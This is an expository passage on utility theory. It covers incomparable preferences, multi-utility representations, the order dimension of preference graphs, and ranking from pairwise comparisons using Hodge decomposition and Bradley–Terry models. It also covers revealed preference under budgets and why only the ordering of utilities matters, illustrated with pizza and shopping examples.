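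Suppose the agent has no strict preference between mushroom and pepperoni pizza, but prefers mushroom with a free drink to mushroom alone. If its preferences are transitive and it considers the two pizzas equally good, it must also prefer mushroom with the drink to pepperoni. It need not if the pizzas are incomparable, so an agent with transitive preferences that lacks this further preference must find them incomparable. Philosophers use this test, known as the small-improvement argument, to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones.

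The test can miss incomparability if the improvement is too large. For example, the mushroom and pepperoni pizzas are incomparable for the agent, but if we add pepperoni to the mushroom pizza, the agent prefers it to the pizza with only pepperoni.

The test can also wrongly indicate incomparability if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Suppose a coffee drinker dislikes sugar and notices a difference of three grains but not of two. She judges a cup with 12 grains exactly as good as one with 13. She prefers a cup with 10 grains to the one with 13, but judges it equal to the one with 12. Her answers fit the pattern of the test even though she has compared every pair.

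The free drink also limits what we can learn about a menu from an order-preserving function. Gorno and Monteiro show that if preferences have any such function, then for each menu they have one whose highest-scoring options are exactly those that nothing else on the menu beats. But different menus may need different functions. If the menu is pepperoni and mushroom, neither beats the other, so the function must give them the same number. For the same reason, if mushroom with the drink replaces mushroom on the menu, the function must give it the same number as pepperoni. No order-preserving function can do both, because mushroom with the drink needs a higher number than mushroom without it.

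We might try to keep one number per outcome and treat close numbers as incomparable. Bosi and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, under which one outcome is better than another exactly when its number is higher by more than 1. The rule works for the four pizzas if plain cheese gets 0, pepperoni 2, mushroom 2.5 and both toppings 4.

The rule fails once a free drink is available with either topping. Suppose the agent prefers each pizza with a drink to the same pizza without one, but can't compare any pepperoni option with any mushroom option. Suppose also that mushroom alone has a number at least as high as pepperoni alone. Mushroom with a drink must be more than 1 above mushroom alone, so it is also more than 1 above pepperoni alone. The rule then implies that the agent prefers mushroom with a drink to pepperoni alone, but the agent has no such preference.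 If pepperoni alone has the higher number, the same argument applies with the pizzas swapped.

### Using several functions

A set of utility functions can represent incomparability. In a multi-utility representation, x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set, so x and y are incomparable when one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher. Two functions are enough to represent the preferences over the four pizzas.

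| | Plain cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both toppings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second function | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pepperoni is at least as good as plain cheese because neither of its numbers is lower, and strictly better because one is higher. Two outcomes are equally good only if they have the same number in every function. Pepperoni and mushroom are incomparable because pepperoni has the higher number in the first function and mushroom has the higher number in the second. Adding a free drink to mushroom might raise its second number from 1 to 1.5. Mushroom with the drink is then better than mushroom alone, but it is still incomparable with pepperoni, which has the higher first number.

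These functions are the utilities of the pizza committee's two members, the pepperoni specialist and the mushroom specialist. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility.

Every finite graph without cycles has a committee like this, with one member for each completion and a utility function for each member that represents that completion. If x is at least as good as y in the graph, every member agrees. If y is strictly better than x, every member ranks y above x. If x and y are incomparable, the two-arrow argument gives one member who prefers x and another who prefers y. The members therefore all agree that x is at least as good as y exactly when that comparison holds in the graph.

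Some committee always fits an agent's preferences, so finding one is not evidence that the agent contains separate parts with their own goals. Different committees can also fit the same preferences. We could replace the two pizza specialists with two people who like both toppings, one preferring pepperoni to mushroom and the other mushroom to pepperoni. This committee would accept and reject the same swaps among the four pizzas.

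Bosi and colleagues propose another kind of representation, in which a function may leave some outcomes without a number. For the pizzas, one function could give 1, 2 and 3 to plain cheese, pepperoni and both toppings, and another could give the same numbers to plain cheese, mushroom and both toppings. No function covers both pepperoni and mushroom, so the representation does not rank them against each other. In an ordinary multi-utility representation, every function has to give both pizzas a number, so if one function ranks pepperoni above mushroom, another must rank it below.

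### How many functions are needed

Some preference graphs need more than two utility functions. The smallest number of functions that can represent a finite graph is its order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. They counted tie-free rankings instead of functions, but the number is the same if the agent isn't indifferent between any two outcomes. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, shows how to turn the functions into rankings. Each ranking starts from a different function and breaks any ties by using the others in a fixed order.

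A single chain has dimension 1, and the pizza diamond has dimension 2. We can plot the diamond by using the two functions as coordinates, with plain cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). One pizza is at least as good as another exactly when it is neither further left nor lower.

Candeal gives an example with six outcomes and dimension 3. We can picture the outcomes as pizzas, one for each of three toppings (pepperoni, mushroom and onion) and one for each pair of toppings. The agent prefers a pizza with two toppings to either pizza with just one of those toppings, and can't compare any other two pizzas.

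Three functions, one for each topping, represent these preferences. To see why two can't, consider the pepperoni pizza and the one with mushroom and onion. They are incomparable, so some function must give pepperoni the higher number. In the same way, some function must put mushroom above pepperoni and onion, and some function must put onion above pepperoni and mushroom. With only two functions, one of them, f, has to do two of these three jobs. If it does the first two, then

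f(pepperoni) > f(mushroom and onion) ≥ f(mushroom) > f(pepperoni and onion) ≥ f(pepperoni),

which is impossible. The other combinations fail in the same way. The six pizzas have 48 completions without ties, but we need only three functions to represent them.

The argument works for more toppings too. If a menu has n toppings and offers each topping alone, plus every pizza that has all the toppings except one, we need n functions. Candeal also has a countable example with this pattern, which amounts to a menu with an endless list of toppings. No finite set of functions can represent the preferences in that example. We can still easily find a single order-preserving function by giving 0 to every pizza with one topping and 1 to all the others.

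A finite set of functions is therefore possible only if incomparability is limited. For countable outcomes, it is enough that at most k of them are mutually incomparable, for some fixed k. By Dilworth's theorem, we can then divide the outcomes into k chains. For each chain, some completion ranks every outcome in the chain above everything incomparable to it. If x and y are incomparable, the completion for x's chain ranks x higher and the completion for y's chain ranks y higher, so k functions are enough.

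Ok (2002) showed in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* that preferences that are, in a sense, "not too incomplete" can be represented by several continuous functions. Evren and Ok (2011) concluded in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that the requirements for representing preferences by a set of functions are "surprisingly weak" unless the set has to be finite.

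One of their results for finite sets concerns "near-complete" preferences, and whether it holds depends on how that term is defined. Bosi, Estevan and Raventós (2024), in *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities*, restate the result and define near-complete to mean that every set of mutually incomparable outcomes is finite. This definition is too weak for the result to hold. We can combine the menus for three toppings, four toppings, five toppings and so on, ranking every pizza on a later menu above every pizza on an earlier one. Mutually incomparable pizzas then all come from the same menu, so every set of them is finite. But the menu with n toppings needs n functions, so no finite set of functions works for all the menus together. The result's continuity conditions don't exclude this example, because we can treat the pizzas as separate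 points, none close to any other. The definition in *Partial Representations of Orderings* avoids the problem by requiring a single limit on the size of every set of mutually incomparable outcomes.

### How far the functions are unique

If preferences are complete, any two utility functions for them differ only by a monotonic transformation. Sets of functions that represent incomplete preferences can differ in more ways. We can apply a different monotonic transformation to each function in a set without affecting any comparison, and we can sometimes add functions. For example, we can add a third function for the pizzas that counts toppings, giving 0 for plain cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both. This changes no comparison, because the topping count never reverses one on which the first two functions agree.

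Even two smallest possible sets of utility functions for the same preferences may not be relabellings of each other. The two specialists' utility functions represent the agent's preferences, and so do the two tie-free completions of the pizza graph. But the pepperoni specialist's function ties plain cheese with mushroom, while neither completion ties any two pizzas, and no monotonic transformation can create or remove a tie.

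One way to get a unique set is to include every function that never gives a lower number to an outcome that is at least as good. Aryal shows that, for finitely many outcomes, this set represents the preferences exactly. Some of its functions carry little information, such as one that gives every pizza the same number, but others supply what is missing. For the pizzas, a function belongs to the set if its numbers satisfy four inequalities, one for each arrow. Adding two functions in the set, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another function in the set.

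*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) finds that the set of utilities for preferences over lotteries is "unique in a well-defined sense", because expected utility puts tighter limits on the functions.

### When the functions exist

With infinitely many outcomes, preferences can have a multi-utility representation even if they have no order-preserving function. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) cites Evren and Ok's result that every transitive preference has such a representation, provided that every outcome is at least as good as itself. The representation uses one function for each outcome z, which gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to all the others.

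If x is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x a lower number than y. Conversely, suppose every function gives x a number at least as high as y's. The function for y gives y a 1, so it must also give x a 1, which means x is at least as good as y.

A set of functions can represent even the lexicographic preference over the square, which has no utility function. The set has one function for each point, and no finite set would be enough. If a finite set represented the preference, a strictly better outcome would have a higher number in at least one function and a lower number in none, so the sum of the functions would preserve the order. Because the lexicographic preference is complete, that sum would be a utility function, which contradicts the fact that it has none.

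| Preferences | One order-preserving function | A finite set of functions | A set of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pizzas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endless toppings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lexicographic square | No | No | Yes |

Gorno and Monteiro show that preferences over a countable set of outcomes have an order-preserving function whenever they have no cycles. For uncountable sets, they add a condition that generalises Debreu's. Debreu required a countable set of outcomes that separates every strictly ranked pair. Gorno and Monteiro instead separate the pairs with countably many non-overlapping groups of outcomes, where no outcome is strictly better than another in its group. The preferences don't need to have such groups themselves, as long as they fit inside a larger ranking that does.

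Gorno and Monteiro apply this condition to the welfare of future generations, using endless sequences that list each generation's welfare. One sequence is at least as good as another if, perhaps after rearranging finitely many generations, no generation is worse off in it. This ranking leaves many sequences incomparable. An order-preserving function for it would be a measure of social welfare that treats generations equally and rises whenever some generation gains and none loses. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Gorno and Monteiro show that this is exactly because the ranking fails their condition. The ranking still has a multi-utility representation, but it needs uncountably many functions. If countably many were enough, we could rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and add them with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to get an order-preserving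 function.

The individual functions in a multi-utility representation need not be order-preserving. The pepperoni specialist's function ties plain cheese with mushroom, so someone who used only that function might choose plain cheese when mushroom, the preferred option, was available. Using an order-preserving function avoids this mistake, but how an agent should choose between incomparable options is a separate question.

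Alcantud and colleagues show that a multi-utility representation made up entirely of order-preserving functions exists exactly when at least one order-preserving function does. They start with any multi-utility representation and one order-preserving function f, then add αf to each function v in the representation, for every positive fraction α. This breaks any tie in v between a better and a worse outcome.

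The construction uses every positive fraction α of f because a large α can hide a disagreement. Suppose f gives 0, 1, 3 and 4 to plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings. If α is 1, adding f to the pepperoni specialist's function gives pepperoni 2 and mushroom 3. Both specialists then rank mushroom higher, so pepperoni and mushroom become comparable. If α is 0.1, the pepperoni specialist's values are 1.1 and 0.3, and the specialists still disagree.

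Requiring every function to be order-preserving can greatly increase the number of functions needed. Suppose a shopper prefers one bundle of apples and bread to another only if it has more of one good and no less of the other, and any amount of each is possible. Two continuous functions, the quantity of apples and the quantity of bread, represent these preferences. But neither is order-preserving, because a bundle can improve while the quantity of one good stays the same. Alcantud and colleagues prove that no finite set of continuous order-preserving functions can represent incomplete preferences when the outcomes form a connected whole, as they do here.

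Suppose we use two weighted averages, one with weights of 0.9 on apples and 0.1 on bread, and the other with these weights reversed. Both rise whenever either quantity does, so both are order-preserving. Now compare 10 apples and 10 loaves with 20 apples and 9.5 loaves. The first average rises from 10 to 18.95 and the second from 10 to 10.55, so both rank the second bundle higher, although the shopper can't compare the two. More extreme weights would avoid this false ranking but still produce one for another pair of bundles. To exclude every false comparison, we need infinitely many weighted averages, in which the weight on either good can be as close to zero as we like.

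The construction with αf also extends the main result of this section to infinite sets. Suppose f is an order-preserving function for the preferences, and a and b are incomparable. A multi-utility representation contains one function that is higher at a and another that is higher at b. Adding a small enough positive multiple of f to each makes both order-preserving without changing how they rank a and b. So whenever an order-preserving function exists, all such functions are monotonic transformations of one another if and only if the preferences are complete. The existence condition is needed because some incomplete preferences, such as the lexicographic square with one extra, incomparable outcome, have no order-preserving functions to compare.

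## Must every pair really be compared?

Completeness is a condition on an agent's preferences, not on the records of them. A graph may lack an arrow between two outcomes because the agent has no preference between them, or because nobody has observed its preference. If a customer has never had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom, the pizzeria's records don't show which she prefers, although she may know.

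We can often infer an unobserved preference from the others, but if the agent has no preference, filling one in misrepresents the agent. niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, treats a missing arrow as incomparability. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat it as a missing value. This suits data like the records Netflix released for a prize competition, in which 99% of the possible ratings of films by viewers are blank, presumably because most viewers had never seen most of the films.

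### The arrows that transitivity supplies

If we know that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, with no ties, we can rank ten outcomes with nine arrows, each linking one outcome to the next in the ranking. Transitivity supplies the other 36. With 500 outcomes, we need 499 arrows, and transitivity supplies the other 124,251.

To fix a single ranking, the arrows have to be in the right places. If there are no ties and no cycles, a graph fixes one ranking exactly when a single path of arrows visits every outcome. The pizza diamond has four arrows, one more than a chain of four outcomes needs, but it still allows two rankings because its longest path visits only three of the four pizzas.

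A path through every outcome is enough to fix the ranking, because any two outcomes lie on it and the arrows lead from one to the other. Such a path is also necessary. Suppose the graph fixes one ranking, and take two neighbours in that ranking. Some path must lead from the lower to the higher, since otherwise we could add an arrow from the higher to the lower and get a different ranking. Every step of this path goes up the ranking, and no outcome lies between the two neighbours, so the path is a single arrow. Joining the arrows between each pair of neighbours gives a path through every outcome.

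If there are ties, we still need a route along the arrows that visits every outcome, but it may have to pass through some outcomes more than once.

### The number of questions

We don't know which n − 1 pairs are neighbours until we know the ranking, so finding the ranking usually takes more than n − 1 questions. There are n! possible rankings without ties. Each question has two possible answers, and in the worst case, the answer leaves at least half of the remaining rankings. We therefore need at least log₂(n!) questions, rounded up to a whole number.

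Ranking four outcomes can take five questions, because four answers can distinguish only 16 of the 24 possible rankings. Five are always enough. We first compare A with B and C with D, then compare the two winners. If A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C, then A is first, C is above D, and only B's place is unknown. B can go above C, between C and D, or below D, and at most two more questions settle which. The number of possible rankings falls from 24 to 12, 6 and 3 over the first three questions, then to at most 2 and finally 1.

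| Outcomes | Pairs | Arrows in a chain | Questions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 22 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 46 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | at least 3,768 |

The lower bound is exact for up to 11 outcomes but not always beyond that. For 16 outcomes, the bound is 45, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth conjectured that 45 questions would be enough. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, disproved this with an exhaustive computer search showing that 46 are necessary.

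The arrows we already know reduce the number of questions we need to ask. *Sorting under Partial Information with Optimal Preprocessing Time via Unified Bound Heaps* (2026) covers this version of the sorting problem, which dates from 1976. If e rankings fit the known arrows, we need at least log₂(e) questions in the worst case, and the best methods need at most a fixed multiple of that. Two rankings without ties fit the pizza diamond, so one question would decide between them, provided the agent could answer it.

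Suppose the agent may find pairs incomparable, and it answers "I can't compare these" every time. Then we have to ask about every pair, because we learn nothing about the other pairs from any answer, and any pair we skip might be one that the agent can compare.

Asking few questions also hides inconsistency. An efficient method skips any pair that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't form a cycle. Most participants in Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire on holiday packages gave intransitive answers. If the questionnaire had skipped the pairs that transitivity settles, every participant would have seemed consistent.

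### Arrows with sizes

If A and C are both better than B, we still can't tell how A compares with C. So a path through the outcomes ranks its two ends only if every step goes from better to worse, or every step goes from worse to better.

If the arrows have sizes, we can compare two outcomes that no arrow joins directly. For example, if A is 3 units above B and C is 1 unit above B, then A is 2 units above C. To score every outcome, we give one a score of 0 and follow the arrows from it in either direction, adding their sizes when we go up and subtracting them when we go down. This works if the graph is connected, meaning that we can get from any outcome to any other along the arrows if we ignore their direction. Any n − 1 arrows that connect the n outcomes are enough.

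The scores are unique up to adding a constant, because we could have started from any number. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own constant, so we can't compare outcomes in different pieces.

Preference sizes give more information than arrows, but using them requires stronger assumptions. Suppose pepperoni is 2 units above plain cheese and mushroom is 3 units above it. Then mushroom is 1 unit above pepperoni, even if the agent has no preference between them. We created that preference by assuming that both improvements lie on one scale.

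### Sizes that disagree

Once the graph is connected, each further arrow closes a loop and lets us check whether the sizes are consistent, because the increases and decreases around a loop should cancel out. Jiang and colleagues compare this to exchange rates. If a loaf trades for two apples and an apple for three eggs, a loaf should trade for six eggs. If it trades for seven, someone can profit by trading around the loop. Exchange rates multiply around a loop, while sizes add, so taking logarithms of the rates turns one problem into the other.

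Suppose A is 3 above B and C is 1 above B, as before, but a direct comparison puts A 2.6 above C instead of 2. No scores fit all three sizes. Jiang and colleagues choose the scores that fit best by least squares, which means making

the sum of w(x, y) × (s(x) − s(y) − d(x, y))²

as small as possible. Here s(x) is the score of x, d(x, y) is the measured size of x's lead over y, and w(x, y) is a weight, such as the number of people who compared the pair. Pairs that nobody compared have a weight of zero.

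| Pair | Measured lead | Lead from the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A over C | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the method spreads the mismatch of 0.6 evenly over the three pairs. The leads from the scores now agree, since 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. The remainder is a steady climb of 0.2 per step from B to C to A and back to B. Splitting the sizes into a part that comes from scores and a part that goes around in loops is called Hodge decomposition, and the split is unique.

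Jiang and colleagues use the size of the looping part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the table, the squares of the looping part add up to 0.12 and those of the measured leads add up to 16.76, so the scores account for over 99% of the total. At the other extreme, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount, every outcome gets the same score and the looping part accounts for the whole total.

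The looping part divides further into loops around triangles and longer loops that can't be built from triangles. Jiang and colleagues imagine asking many gourmets to compare a wide range of foods. The gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistencies are then mostly in triangles of similar foods, so the ranking is unreliable within each group but reliable between them.

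If every pair has a size, checking the triangles is enough, because a mismatch in any longer loop means there is a mismatch in at least one triangle. This fails when pairs are missing. The pizza diamond contains no triangles, but the sizes from plain cheese to both toppings may add up to different totals through pepperoni and through mushroom.

### Repairing cycles without sizes

When the arrows have no sizes, we can remove cycles by reversing as few arrows as possible. In niplav's example with four outcomes, the agent prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but also D to A. Every cycle includes the preference for D over A, so reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C, D. No other single reversal removes all the cycles.

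We could also give every arrow a size of 1 and use Hodge decomposition. When every pair has an arrow, each outcome's score depends only on its wins minus its losses. A and B each win two comparisons and lose one, while C and D each win one and lose two, so this method ties A with B and C with D. It loses the agent's preferences for A over B and C over D. The two repairs give different utility functions for the same record, and we can't determine from the record which to use.

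*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares the two methods in detail. Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of outcomes grows. Least squares is fast and always gives a single result if we allow ties. The fewest-changes method can give several, because different rankings can be equally close to the original graph. In a cycle of three outcomes, for example, reversing any one arrow gives a ranking, so there are three equally good repairs.

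Missing arrows add to the problem. The essay's count covers all 33,554,432 directed graphs with five outcomes, including incomplete graphs and graphs with arrows from an outcome to itself. On average, 9.43 rankings tie for closest to a graph, and only about 10% of the graphs have a single closest ranking.

Repairing cycles makes most sense if they come from mistakes. Jiang and colleagues point out that they may not, since even one person can have cyclic preferences when weighing several criteria, as the flat-hunter did earlier. If we reverse one of her three preferences, a utility function can represent the resulting ordering, but that ordering breaks the rule she used to choose.

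### Sizes from choice frequencies

A person who says which of two outcomes she prefers doesn't say by how much. But if she faces the same choice repeatedly and her answer sometimes changes, we can try to infer how strongly she prefers one outcome from how often she chooses it. This requires a model of why her choices vary.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each outcome x a positive number w(x) and assumes that

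the probability of choosing x over y = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)).

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) also writes the probability of choosing x over y as 1/(1 + e^−(β(x) − β(y))), where the score β(x) is log w(x). The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y and serves as the size of the arrow. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so statisticians usually set one score to 0 or make the scores add up to 0.

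Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for C over B. Dividing 9 by 1.5 gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, so the model predicts that A beats C 6/7 of the time, or 85.7%.

Louis Thurstone's 1927 model assumes that how good an outcome seems varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution around its score. The agent picks whichever outcome seems better at the time. In the equal-variance version, every outcome varies independently and by the same amount. The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ(s(x) − s(y)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The unit is chosen so that the difference in how good two outcomes seem has a standard deviation of 1. A success rate of 90% corresponds to a lead of 1.28, and a success rate of 60% to a lead of 0.25. A's score is therefore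 1.03 above C's, and the model predicts that A beats C 84.8% of the time.

The two predictions are close because the models make similar assumptions. The frequencies alone allow a much wider range. Suppose the agent follows a ranking each time but switches between three of them:

- C, then A, then B: 60% of the time
- A, then B, then C: 30% of the time
- B, then C, then A: 10% of the time

A still beats B 90% of the time and C still beats B 60% of the time, but A beats C only 30% of the time. With other rankings, A could beat C every time without changing the first two frequencies.

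The sizes also depend on how much the choices vary, which may have little to do with how much the agent cares. Someone who slightly prefers pepperoni to mushrooms but never wavers will choose pepperoni every time, and so will someone who can't stand mushrooms. This matters when researchers use such models to infer the utilities of people or language models.

### When Bradley–Terry scores exist

Researchers usually estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, but such scores may not exist. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and there are no other data, raising A's score always makes those results more probable, so no finite score is the best estimate. Butler and Whelan analyse this case, in which the estimated probability of choosing A reaches 1, among others in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates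 in the Bradley-Terry model*.

In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for the estimates to exist and be unique up to the arbitrary constant. However we split the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group must have beaten one in the other at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow for every observed win, we must be able to get from any outcome to any other by following the arrows.

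Wu and colleagues describe the two ways Ford's condition can fail. If nobody has compared the two groups, the data don't determine the gap between their scores. If one group has won every comparison with the other, the gap grows without limit. A graph that is connected when we ignore direction rules out only the first problem. We can't check for the second in advance, because it depends on the results. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) therefore looks for conditions under which a set of comparisons will probably satisfy Ford's condition.

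If the percentages come from ten comparisons of each pair, B beat A once and C four times, so A, B and C satisfy Ford's condition. A perfectly consistent agent, whose choices always follow a strict ranking, fails the condition because its best outcome never loses. It has a utility function but no finite Bradley–Terry scores. Estimating sizes from choices therefore requires some of the inconsistency that a utility function rules out.

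*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that the Thurstone estimates fail to exist in the same circumstances. It proposes adjusting the win counts so that the graph always meets the condition. The scores then exist, but the gaps between them depend partly on the adjustment.

### Choices from budgets

Economists often have no direct comparisons, only records of what people bought and at what prices. They can still infer preferences from these records. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost less than x, she reveals that she strictly prefers x, assuming that she could always use the difference to buy a bundle slightly better than y.

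Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. A shopper spends 10 each week, buying 2 apples and 4 loaves in the first and 4 apples and 2 loaves in the second. Each week, the bundle she bought in the other week would have cost only 8. She has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so her choices form a cycle.

Economists call the absence of such cycles the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) defines it as the requirement that if a chain of revealed preferences makes x at least as good as y, no choice may directly reveal that y is strictly better than x.

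Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits a finite record of this kind if and only if the record satisfies GARP. A utility function fits if, in every week, no bundle the shopper could afford has a higher utility than the one she bought. The record usually leaves many pairs of bundles unranked, but if it satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that fits it and ranks every pair.

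The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) constructs the function. For each week t, it finds a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t), and then sets

U(x) = the lowest value, over all weeks t, of u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of x at week t's prices − amount spent in week t).

If the record satisfies GARP, we can choose these numbers so that the bundle the shopper bought in week t has utility u(t). Any other bundle she could afford that week costs no more than she spent, so the expression for week t is at most u(t) for that bundle. Its utility is therefore also at most u(t), because U takes the lowest value over all the weeks.

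A second shopper faces the same prices but buys 6 apples and 2 loaves in the first week, and 2 apples and 6 loaves in the second. She also spends 10 each week, but the other week's bundle would have cost 14, so her choices reveal no preference between the two. If we set both values of u to 0 and both values of λ to 1, the utility of a apples and b loaves is the lower of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10, which is 0 for both bundles.

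We could also set u to 1 for the first week, which makes the first bundle better, or to −1, which makes it worse. All three functions fit her choices, and no monotonic transformation turns one into another. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that, unless the observed choices reveal that x is at least as good as y, some preference that fits them ranks y strictly above x. The shopper may also find the two bundles incomparable, since she never had to choose between them.

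Afriat's function is also concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles never has a lower utility than the corresponding average of their utilities. This concavity comes from the construction and isn't evidence about the shopper's preferences. With fixed prices, any finite record that satisfies GARP fits a concave function, so no such record could show that her preferences lack this property. Quah and Tang (2026) explain in *Revealed Convex Preference* that this can change when unit prices rise with the quantity bought, though not when they fall, as with bulk discounts. Some records then fit a utility function but no preference under which a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of them.

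## Why does only the ordering matter when outcomes are certain?

When outcomes are certain, an agent knows which outcome each option will bring. If its preferences are complete and transitive, every finite menu has a best option, one at least as good as everything else on the menu. Given a utility function u for those preferences, the best options are the ones with the highest u.

We showed earlier that if f is a monotonic transformation, f(u) is also a utility function for the same preferences. Maximizing either u or f(u) therefore selects the same best options from every menu.

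The best options from every pair of outcomes determine the ordering. On a menu of x and y, x alone is best if u(x) > u(y), y alone is best if u(x) < u(y), and both are best if u(x) = u(y). If two utility functions give the same best options for every pair, they therefore order the outcomes in the same way, and by the earlier uniqueness proof they are monotonic transformations of each other. Even if we knew the best options on every possible menu, we would know only the ordering of the utilities.

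### Transformations that change the choice

The proof needs f to be strictly increasing. Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish such functions from nondecreasing ones, which never fall but may stay level. Suppose plain cheese, pepperoni and both toppings have utilities 1, 2 and 3, and f lowers every number above 2 to 2. The new numbers are 1, 2 and 2. If the menu is pepperoni and both toppings, the agent prefers both toppings, but the two options now have the same number. Where f is level, a best option still has the highest number on the menu, but worse options can tie with it. These ties can't occur if the level stretch contains at most one of the utilities, so f could be level between 2.2 and 2.8 without affecting the ordering.

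A decreasing transformation reverses the ranking. Multiplying the three utilities by −1 gives −1, −2 and −3, so plain cheese, the worst pizza, now has the highest number.

Some transformations rise in one range and fall in another. Squaring preserves the ordering when all utilities are zero or more, but can change it when some are negative. Earlier we gave the four pizzas utilities of 5, −1, −1 and −17, with the both-toppings pizza at 5 and plain cheese at −17. Squaring gives 25, 1, 1 and 289, which moves plain cheese from last to first.

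### A shopper with 12 to spend

A shopper has an income of 12. Apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she can buy fractions of either. Her utility from x apples and y loaves is xy.

If she buys y loaves, she has 12 − 2y left for apples, so her utility is (12 − 2y)y. We can rewrite this as 18 − 2(y − 3)², which is highest when y is 3. She therefore buys 6 apples and 3 loaves.

| Apples | Loaves | xy | log(xy) |
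|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.30 |

The last column uses natural logarithms. The logarithm is strictly increasing, so the same bundle comes first.

Her trade-off rate is also the same. This is the amount of bread per apple that would just make up for losing a small quantity of apples. Under xy, utility rises at a rate of y as x increases and at a rate of x as y increases, so the trade-off rate is y/x loaves per apple. Under log(xy), which equals log x + log y, the two rates are 1/x and 1/y, and their ratio is again y/x. Any smooth transformation with a positive slope multiplies both rates by the same number, which cancels when we divide one by the other.

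At the bundle she buys, the trade-off rate is half a loaf per apple, which matches the prices. With 8 apples and 2 loaves, it would be only a quarter of a loaf. She could then give up an apple, buy half a loaf with the money and be better off.

The marginal utility of income, which is the rate at which her utility rises as she gets more to spend, does depend on the function. With an income of m she buys m/2 apples and m/4 loaves. Under xy her utility is m²/8, which rises at a rate of m/4, or 3 when her income is 12. Under log(xy) her utility is 2 log m − log 8, which rises at a rate of 2/m, or 1/6 at the same income. As her income grows, the rate increases under xy, decreases under log(xy), and stays at about 0.35 under the square root of xy.

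| Income | xy | Square root of xy | log(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 4.24 | 2.89 |
| 24 | 72 | 8.49 | 4.28 |
| 36 | 162 | 12.73 | 5.09 |
| Gain from 12 to 24 | 54 | 4.24 | 1.39 |
| Gain from 24 to 36 | 90 | 4.24 | 0.81 |

We can't tell from this shopper's purchases whether money matters less to her as she gets richer. That claim is true under one utility function, false under another and borderline under the third, but all three predict the same purchases at every income and every set of prices.

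### What stays the same

| Feature | Same under every monotonic transformation? |
|---|---|
| Ranking of bundles | Yes |
| Indifference curves, such as all the bundles with xy = 18 | Yes |
| Trade-off rates | Yes |
| Differences between utilities | No |
| Ratios of utilities | No |
| Whether marginal utility rises or falls | No |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these preferences, and so do utilities of 100, 0 and −8. In the first set, moving from milk to coffee is as big a gain as moving from coffee to tea, but in the second the gains are 8 and 100. Tea has one and a half times the utility of coffee in the first set, while in the second the ratio is undefined because coffee has a utility of 0.

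### From Pareto to Samuelson

Pareto reached this conclusion in stages, starting with "ophelimity", his word for the satisfaction a person gets from goods. Cirillo reports that, according to Pierre Boven, Pareto later replaced ophelimity with indices of it, and finally with a theory of choice that needed neither. To find what a person will choose, we need only an index that rises when the person moves to a preferred position.

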